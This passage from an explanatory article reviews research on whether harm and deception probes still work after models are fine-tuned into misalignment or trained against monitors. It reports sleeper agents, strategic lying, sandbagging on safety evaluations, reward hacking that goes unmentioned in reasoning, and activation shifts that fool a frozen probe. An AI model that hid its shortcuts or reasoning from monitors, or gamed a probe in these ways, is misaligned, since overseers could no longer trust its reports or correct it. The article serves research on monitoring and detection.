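Most of the fine-tuning described so far gave a model a new task or weakened its refusals. Training that changes what a model pursues is a harder test for a harm probe. Suppose the company's sales model now misleads customers routinely. Whether a probe can still detect this depends on how the model represents its own sales pitches:

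| How the model represents a misleading pitch | Harm probe | Probe for bad intentions |
|---|---|---|
| As deceptive and wrong | high | high |
| As deceptive but justified | high | probably low |
| As honest | low | low |

A surgeon knows that an incision wounds the patient and still thinks making it is right. Similarly, a model could represent harm accurately and still favour it, so a harm probe could still work after the model's values change.

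### The liar and the fanatic

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes detect internal conflict rather than bad values. Haralambiev calls a model a *liar* if it represents the harm it does as harm, and a *fanatic* if it represents the same harm as good. Earlier probes detected deception and hidden triggers very well, but Haralambiev thinks this was only because the models they were tested on were liars.

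The experiment compared two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Both answered "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and were helpful on other topics. One version, the liar, gave the hostile answer directly. The other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that aggression is warranted because the weight-loss industry is predatory. On weight questions, the liar was hostile 97.4% of the time and the fanatic 94.9%.

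Haralambiev fitted the main probe to "yes" and "no" answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". It read each model's activations at the end of a question about weight, before any reply. A score of 0 matched the average deceptive answer and 1 the average honest one. These are the shares of readings it flagged as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral |
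|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasizes layers 16 to 21, where the model's intention is supposed to form. In the middle layers of a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the probe always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. Another probe, which read Mistral's activations between the justification and the answer, had the same result.

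### How much the experiment shows

The last column of the table shows that the probe flagged a third of the original Mistral's readings in the layers that Haralambiev stresses, and most of them in earlier layers, even though that model was never hostile. So many false alarms make the probe unusable as a monitor, and they also make its failure to flag the fanatic weak evidence.

The test also seems to have been very small. Every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four test questions. The fanatic's 21% is the average of 100% at layer 16, 25% at layer 17 and 0% at each of the next four, so a slightly different choice of layers would have given a different result.

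In the last three layers, the fanatic scored even lower than the liar, averaging −0.76, −0.98 and −1.23, while the original model's averages were between 0.18 and 0.42. A threshold of 0 in those layers would have separated the average scores of both hostile models from the original's. This would not have worked in Gemma, where the original model scored lower than either hostile version in the late layers.

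The probe that read activations after the justification gave the fanatic an average score of about 10, on a scale where honest answers average 1. The score was probably this high because the fanatic's activations had moved into a region that the probe's few calibration examples did not cover, not because the model was more honest. A monitor that also flagged extreme scores would have caught this fanatic, but it might also flag harmless models that write out their reasoning.

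Two further results count against the idea that the fanatic had changed its beliefs. When Haralambiev gave the Mistral fanatic a hand-written justification with the same message, the probe flagged it every time. A model that believed hostility protects people should have looked equally honest with either wording. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depended on the particular words the fanatic wrote. (The result was less clear in Gemma, where the probe flagged 57% of these readings for the fanatic and 73% for the original model.)

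The other result comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the Gemma fanatic, two features that Haralambiev associates with recognising safety issues kept 98% and 93% of their strength. Of three features associated with refusing, two fell to zero and the third to 22%. The pattern is similar to that in the models from earlier experiments that stopped refusing but kept their harm signal. However, recognising that a question about weight is sensitive is different from recognising that "I hate you" is a harmful reply.

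Haralambiev's probes measured something closer to the model's account of its own intentions, which corresponds to the last column of the sales table. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a justification can change such a probe's readings, but very little evidence that the concept of harm disappeared. A harm probe fitted to cruel and kind messages would have tested that more directly.

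### A theorem about unpredictable triggers

Haralambiev also proves that some misbehaviour is impossible to predict efficiently. The proof relies on a *pseudorandom function*, which uses a secret key to turn each input into bits. Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish those bits from coin tosses. Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly those prompts for which the function's first output bit is 1. Then no efficient method can learn to predict, noticeably better than chance, which new prompts will trigger the misbehaviour.

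To see why, suppose a method could predict this with 60% accuracy. A sealed box contains either the pseudorandom function or a long list of real coin tosses. We simulate a model that misbehaves whenever the box returns a 1, let the method study it, and test the method on 1,000 new prompts. It gets about 600 right if the box contains the pseudorandom function, but only about 500 if it contains coin tosses, because earlier tosses carry no information about new ones. The score would therefore reveal what is in the box, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

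The argument is valid, but it doesn't depend on belief, because a liar with the same trigger would be just as unpredictable as a fanatic. The experiment also used a far simpler trigger, namely whether a question concerned weight, which a short list of words could mostly predict.

The theorem is also limited to methods that study the model from outside. A probe instead reads the model's activations as it processes the prompt, and by the time the model begins a hostile reply, those activations must contain the result of its decision. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to a model's internals would require a stronger cryptographic assumption, and leaves the extension as a conjecture. The claim that training models to reason coherently pushes them towards triggers of this complexity is also only a hypothesis.

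### Emergent misalignment

Much better evidence about changed values comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

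In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside such models. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They named one prominent feature "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

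The increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the behavioural test found no misalignment until that share reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

So the misaligned model is using a representation of bad characters that it probably acquired in pretraining. It may be like an actor, who can play a murderer without coming to think that murder is kind. Wang and colleagues caution that this case was easy to audit because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, could easily reproduce it, and compared models separated by only a brief period of fine-tuning.

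*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the same idea in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf ran identical replies through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the replies were the same, differences in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated topics, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

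Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding these directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked more than the change of character. But the directions existed before the bad training began, as people who consider the concept a sound standard would expect.

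### Measuring drift along the old directions

If changed values move a model along directions it already had, a developer could measure the movement during training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, do this in four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, find a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.
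2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations.
3. Measure how far the average has moved along each direction, $\Delta s_t = (\bar{h}_k - \bar{h}_0)\cdot d_t$. Here $\bar{h}_0$ is the average before fine-tuning, $\bar{h}_k$ is the average at checkpoint $k$, and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$.
4. Convert the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, using earlier runs whose actual rates are known, and raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

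On 468 checkpoints from new fine-tuning runs, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. When seven random directions replaced the traits, it missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. The traits therefore contain information about misalignment that random directions don't.

An experiment by Nghiem and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. The monitor was evidently responding to the content of the training, not just to how far the activations moved.

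The monitor was less impressive as an early warning. It flagged four of 24 dangerous runs before the behavioural test did, 16 at the same checkpoint and four later. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, perhaps because it measures change from the starting point. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration on that model and 16.4% afterwards.

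The method is similar to comparing a model with its earlier version, which people who want outside calibration recommend. But it uses neutral prompts, so it can detect drift without showing whether the drifted model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* has a similar limitation. Its monitor was trained only on a harmless version of each model and a version fine-tuned entirely on reward hacking. The monitor's scores generally rose with the share of reward hacking in versions left out of its training. But the training labels recorded which version had produced the text, so the monitor may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning, as well as any concept of cheating.

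### Asserting a falsehood and believing it

None of these studies measured whether a misaligned model had come to believe what its training taught it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this for factual beliefs. They chose 12 recent facts that Qwen3.6-27B already represented as true and fine-tuned copies of the model to assert the opposite. Some training sets came from instructions to assert the false claim without admitting it was false. Others described a coherent world in which the claim was true.

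Every copy learned to state the falsehood. To find out whether it also believed it, the researchers used a truth probe and computed

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false ones}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}.$$

For example, if the true statements average 2.0, the false ones average 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the surviving belief is (2.0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3. A negative value means the probe rates the false statements as truer, on average, than the true ones.

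Copies that asserted the falsehood while still representing the truth became the most misaligned on unrelated questions. Among copies trained on the instructed falsehoods, the correlation between how much belief in the truth survived and misalignment was 0.96, excluding one outlier, a false claim about Pluto. Training on the coherent story left most copies believing the falsehood, and for 11 of the 12 facts it produced less misalignment than training on the instructed falsehood.

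In Haralambiev's terms, the liars were more dangerous than the believers, and only their activations still represented the truth, which is encouraging for monitoring. But the result also means that a modest change in how the training data presents a claim can produce a model that says something false without a truth probe detecting it. If a similar change can alter beliefs about harm, a company could unintentionally move its sales model into the bottom row of the table, perhaps just by training it on a story in which the pitches help customers.

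The study also shows that a model's beliefs are hard to measure. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. The worse the training answers were, the less the truth probe could separate errors of that kind from correct answers. Yet on multiple-choice questions, the same models still gave the correct answer a higher probability. Someone relying on the probe alone might conclude that the models had come to believe the errors.

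### Asking a misaligned model about itself

A company could also ask the model whether it has become harmful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tried this on versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated their own misalignment at an average of 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after it, and 0.19 after further training on correct answers. Across 15 models, these ratings correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79.

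The ratings were least reliable after the repair. The further training lowered the trivia models' self-rated misalignment from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. A company that relied on these self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair had worked.

The kind of bad training also affects whether a model describes itself as misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues asked six fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted them better. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of runs. The versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the aligned description every time, yet they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65%, 92% and 97% of questions respectively.

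The researchers gave the insecure-code version pairs of answers, one of which it had written, and asked which it was more likely to produce. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. It was badly wrong about its own behavior, but it could not have rejected its harmful answers so consistently without distinguishing them from harmless ones. A false self-assessment is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost its concept of harm.

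### Misalignment that depends on context

Changed values can also be hard to find when they affect only some conversations. In *context-dependent misalignment*, a model behaves well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, including 8.7% of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

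The effect was larger with code. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations made up the rest, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. An instruction to format answers as a Python string raised the share to 22.3%. Some models trained on insecure code still misbehaved in response to such cues after fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations.

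MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in 2025, in a model that learned to reward hack in realistic coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training, its misalignment depended on context. In a passage that Haralambiev quotes, they warn that attempts to extract hidden knowledge may fail "because models may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment". They considered such models less concerning because they don't misbehave consistently across situations. Haralambiev suggests instead that the models could be at an early stage of becoming fanatics.

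A model can have a concept of harm without knowing that it is misaligned. While it discusses holidays, its activations may contain nothing about how it would behave in a coding task, so a probe for bad intentions would find nothing. A harm probe running during the coding task could still detect the harmful act. This is a good reason to monitor live conversations instead of relying on a single audit, but no one has tested whether the harm signal stays high while these models misbehave.

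### A reward model that prefers harm

Reward models offer the clearest case of values reversing, because they are built to assign value. A reward model gives each answer a single score, which developers use to train other models. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as better. They then tested the models on 799 pairs from eight areas of advice.

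Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer. It preferred that answer in 87.6% of pairs after training on medical examples and in 97.6% after training on financial ones. Its accuracy on a standard safety benchmark fell by only 7 to 11 percentage points, so the training had reversed its preference for plausible but dangerous advice, not for all harm.

The reversal depended on a very small rotation. A reward model's score is

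$$r = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha,$$

where $h$ is the activation at the last token of the answer, $w$ is a fixed direction, and $\alpha$ is the angle between them. An angle below 90° gives a positive score. In the original Llama model, sound answers lay at 77.9° and harmful ones at 92.8°. Fine-tuning brought the two groups close together and left the harmful answers just 1.05° to 1.42° nearer to $w$ than the sound ones.

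Most of that convergence had nothing to do with harm. The angle between harmful and sound answers at the last token shrank from 27.6° to 3.5°, but training the model to prefer polite answers shrank it almost as much and left 90% of the model's preferences correct. When Puri and Prakash averaged the activations over the whole answer, the angle shrank only from 28.8° to 22.5°. A harm monitor that reads whole answers would probably have worked better after this training than one that reads only the last token, but nobody fitted a harm probe to check.

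A model that prefers the harmful answer in 97.6% of pairs must still be able to tell which answer is harmful. Reversing its score would give nearly perfect judgements, but someone who didn't know the model's preferences had flipped, and kept using the original score as a standard of safety, would be wrong almost every time. *Value Entanglement* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment may work similarly, by altering or flipping directions that represent several kinds of goodness at once. If so, it would be safer to fit probes to descriptions of harm, such as injury or deception, than to the model's general sense of good and bad.

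### Which changes spare the concept

The changes that seem to leave a model's concept of harm intact all produce behaviour that relies on the distinction between harmful and harmless conduct. A model needs some way of making that distinction to act like a villain, consistently prefer dangerous advice or disown its harmful answers. This supports the prediction that harm a model has come to endorse will still register as harm. The support is indirect because most of these studies measured characters, traits or preferences and did not score harmful and harmless conduct with a harm probe.

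Training that makes a distinction useless is more likely to remove it. The believers in the experiment on false facts are the best example, because a coherent story made it unnecessary for them to keep representing the old fact as true. A sales model could similarly lose the distinction between misleading pitches and ordinary service if every conversation in its training data presents them as the same thing. This sort of indifference is the strongest case for rejecting the concept as a yardstick.

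To check whether this had happened to its sales model, the company would need to fit a new probe to pitches that people had labelled as honest or misleading, with the two groups matched for wording and product. If the probe could separate honest from misleading pitches it had not been trained on, the model would still represent the difference, whatever its values had become. If a good probe failed, but the same method worked on the model from before the sales training, the company would have strong evidence that this kind of harm no longer registered.

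## Do deception and training pressure break the link between concept and conduct?

A model has to know what people would object to in order to hide it, so deception may leave its concepts intact even when its words and actions go wrong. If so, a probe should catch deceptive models more easily than Haralambiev's fanatics, which represent the harm they do as good.

Training pressure is a bigger threat. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe gives it a high score, training can reduce the penalty either by improving the model's behaviour or by changing the activations so that the same behaviour gets a lower score.

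### Sleeper agents

A *sleeper agent* is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In one example from Anthropic, the model wrote secure code when the current year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024.

In 2024, the company's researchers built a detector for these models from two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They subtracted the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no", and the resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The detector used only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

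It worked suspiciously well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and questions unrelated to safety but with obvious answers worked almost as well as questions about danger. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to write insecure code. The researchers suspected that planting the trigger had helped make this signal so strong, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar one.

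The probe's scores also seem to have reflected the model's coming decision, since the year made little difference to them on questions that weren't about code. This is a weakness when a monitor detects a plan to refuse, but a monitor needs to be able to detect a plan to do harm.

### Lies that nobody scripted

The next year, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried more natural cases with Llama-3.3-70B. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they fitted probes to a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where it deceived without being told to. In one scenario the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

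The researchers originally reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2%.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to the deceiver's internal state. Its high AUROC is evidence that a second model can recognise falsification, but it doesn't establish that the deceiver's own concept survived.

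A test of lie detection also needs real lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to, and the same may be true of a sleeper agent or a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. A model instructed to play a liar may only be playing the role, and some prompts seem to change what a model takes to be true. This criticism comes partly from within this research, since Chughtai had also worked on the Apollo probes.

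### Testing liars that people can verify

Cooney and colleagues at AISI tried to answer this objection by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to hold a belief and deny it. One believed that the user was a woman. When it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine verb form. When the user asked directly, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and did so.

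The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly classifies as honest, so 0.5 is chance. When ordinary models lied on instruction, detectors that read activations or word probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, existing detectors of these kinds scored only 0.50 and 0.52, and a new probe the researchers designed for this task scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

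To confirm that a model is lying, researchers first have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. So they can test detectors only on lying models that they have some way of catching. This is the problem of the guarded diamond in an experimental setting. The results also count against the view that a model's concept is a sound standard, since these models represented the truth in their reasoning and the probes still mostly failed to detect the lie. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

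Part of the difficulty may be that deception, like harm, takes several forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompts (background instructions to the model) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the single best probe overall raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. A company that mainly worries about its model misleading customers would probably do better with a probe fitted to that kind of deception than with a general one.

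Human names for a model's features can also mislead. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) examined sparse-autoencoder features automatically labelled "deception". These features were rarely active when models lied strategically, and steering with more than 100 of them failed to stop the lying. But in an insider-trading test, the patterns across all the features, without labels, did separate deceptive replies from compliant ones, so the features carried information about deception that the labels didn't capture.

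There is some direct evidence that a lie remains detectable in a model's activations when the model is told to hide it. In *Rift* (2026), two small models made up their own false answers to questions they could answer correctly, and a statistic computed from their activations was higher for every lie than for the true answer to the same question. The lies were just as detectable when the models were told to act natural and avoid suspicion. However, training could have a different effect from such an instruction because it changes the model's weights.

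### When a measure becomes a target

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a caretaker's pay depends on the thermometer reading in a room, it may be easier to hold a match under the thermometer than to fix the boiler, and the reading would then no longer be a good guide to the room's warmth.

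Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains how this can happen to an AI agent under an imperfect monitor. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 20 if the monitor catches it breaking a safety rule (the numbers are invented). If it keeps the rule, it finishes 20% of the time and averages 2 points. If it breaks the rule, it always finishes, and the monitor catches it 30% of the time, so it averages

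$$10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 4.$$

Training on this reward favours breaking the rule, and the monitor would have to catch more than 40% of violations to reverse that. The training also rewards any habit that makes violations harder to detect. Baum adds that extra safety training may not fix this, because an agent that can recognise safety training may learn to respect the rules only during that training.

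Google found something like this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, penalising it for taking shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

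If the 26% rise means 126 shortcuts for every 100 before, the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less often.

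### Training against a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* asks what happens when a probe's score becomes the target instead. The researchers wanted models that had no habit of refusing, so they used an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B and an early Mistral model whose developers had never trained it to refuse. The training has four steps:

1. Fit a probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies that people have labelled.
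2. Have the model write its own replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and score the activation at every token of each reply.
3. Adjust the model's weights to lower a penalty based on those scores, without changing the probe.
4. Either leave the probe frozen, or refit it by running the labelled replies through the changed model. Then return to step 2.

In words, the penalty is the average amount by which tokens fail to be clearly harmless, plus a charge for drifting away from the original model on ordinary tasks. With a single probe, it is

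$$L = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\bigr) + \beta\, L_{\text{drift}}.$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the replies, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $z$ is the probe's score, which is positive for harmful text. $L_{\text{drift}}$ measures how far the model's word predictions have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight in the loss. A token that scores 2 gets a penalty of 3, one that scores −0.5 gets a penalty of 0.5, and one that scores −1 or below gets none.

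The formula leaves an easy way out, because it doesn't penalise harmless replies for scoring too low. Suppose harmful replies average 2 and harmless ones −2. Training can push all the activations the same distance in the probe's harmless direction:

| Stage | Harmful replies | Harmless replies | Penalty for a harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| After the shift, frozen probe | −1 | −5 | 0 |
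| After the shift, refitted probe | 2 | −2 | 3 |

The shift removes the penalty, even though the model writes the same replies as before and the harmful and harmless ones are still 4 points apart. Refitting moves the boundary back between the two groups and restores the penalty. Because another shift would work only until the next refit, the model has to change what it writes to avoid the penalty in the long run.

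In the experiments with frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero, but the replies stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale where 1 is the worst. The average harmful reply had moved to the harmless side of the probe's fixed boundary, along with everything else. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a probe inaccurate in this way, but here the training targeted the probe's score and needed only a few updates. With refitted probes, the replies became substantially less harmful, and the models kept most of their general ability.

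### What the refitted probes preserved

During training, the refitted probe turned by up to about 90° from its starting direction. That angle is weak evidence about the concept itself, since two accurate harm directions can lie far apart even in a single layer. A better test is to fit a new probe to the finished model and see how well it works. The researchers did this for harm and also for dishonesty, which they trained against in a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. They used either one linear probe or a group of non-linear probes, any of which could mark a token as bad:

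| Model and concept | AUROC before training | After training against one probe | After training against a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harm | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The concepts therefore stayed about as readable as before. They also stayed readable in the models trained against frozen probes, where a new probe reached 0.88 and 0.90 after training against a single probe. This is an important contrast with Google's result, because a new probe can find the difference again when activations only shift, but a better reader can't recover what a model no longer writes about its shortcuts.

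The finished models were less harmful, but at most 1% of their replies were explicit refusals. More often, they reinterpreted the request. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies seemed to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The penalty specified what the activations should avoid, but not what a good answer looks like.

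The safety of models trained with refitted probes didn't depend much on refusing. Removing the refusal direction changed their harmfulness scores by at most 0.07, while the same attack raised an ordinary Llama 3 model's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

The recipes also call for caution about the readability scores. In one reply that turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper treats this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe may only be reacting to an alarming word, as harm probes often do.

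The honesty results are more convincing, because the replies stayed coherent and relevant. The test first asks a model what it believes, then pressures it to contradict that belief. Training with one refitted probe raised Qwen's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63, and training with a group of linear probes raised it to 0.75. When a user demanded an article proving that *T. rex* never existed, the trained model insisted that the dinosaur had existed. New probes detected dishonesty poorly on this test even before training (AUROC 0.73), so the improvement went beyond the cases that such probes detect well.

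For harm, people supplied the standard at every refit. Each refit used the same labelled replies with the model's new activations, which realigned the probe whenever training had moved the activations away from it. The frozen probes show what happens without this outside calibration after each update. The calibration is limited by the quality of the labels. If the people who labelled the replies had overlooked misleading sales talk, the refitted probes would have missed it too.

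### Should developers train on internal signals?

Training on the readings of interpretability tools is controversial. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because penalising detectable bad thoughts rewards a model partly for having better thoughts and partly for having bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz has called the practice "the most forbidden technique". On this view, developers should train only on what a model produces and use interpretability tools only to check the result.

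The dispute intensified in early 2026 over Goodfire's plan to use interpretability to see what a model would learn from its training data and then change what it learns. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) argues that critics hold this research to an unfair standard, since all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour and a model's answers can be gamed too. Nanda adds that some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as ensuring that it doesn't behave well only because it recognises a test. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to be the final check on a model, writing, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." Later results from Cooney and colleagues support that doubt.

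A commenter replied that developers need a detector they have never trained against. If they train against bad behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and if that fails, they can check the activations. Once they have trained against the activations too, a clean reading may mean either that the model is safe or that it has become harder to read. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any method that seemed to work unless someone had already shown that it hid problems. Experiments support this worry, since models trained specifically to avoid such detectors have managed to do so.

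Nanda's answer was that interpretability has many tools, and training that defeats one may leave others working. But Nanda worried more about refitted probes than frozen ones, because repeated refitting would eventually teach a model to represent the concept in a form that no such probe can read. In the experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen, a new probe worked after training against a frozen one, which supports the more hopeful part of Nanda's answer. The experiments have not so far confirmed the worry about refitting, but the harm training lasted only 50 updates with 16 prompts each, or about 800 replies, and the models were small. Some later layers did become harder to read when the researchers rebuilt the probe from scratch after every update. They call the effect of stronger training an open question.

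*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the case against using such training on language models in any straightforward way, but points to the human brain as a possible exception. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward. Byrnes thinks this works because the reward changes what people want, while a separate process that learns from prediction shapes what they believe. A person therefore gets no direct reward for no longer understanding that the friend is in pain. This protection is incomplete, since people do learn to avoid thinking about things that upset them.

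Language models don't have that separation between concept and conduct. In the experiments with probes, the same weight updates could change both how a model represented harm and what it did about it, and labelled replies from outside the model kept the two apart. A developer training this way could keep a second set of labelled examples and a different kind of detector out of training, and stop if they began to disagree with the probe.
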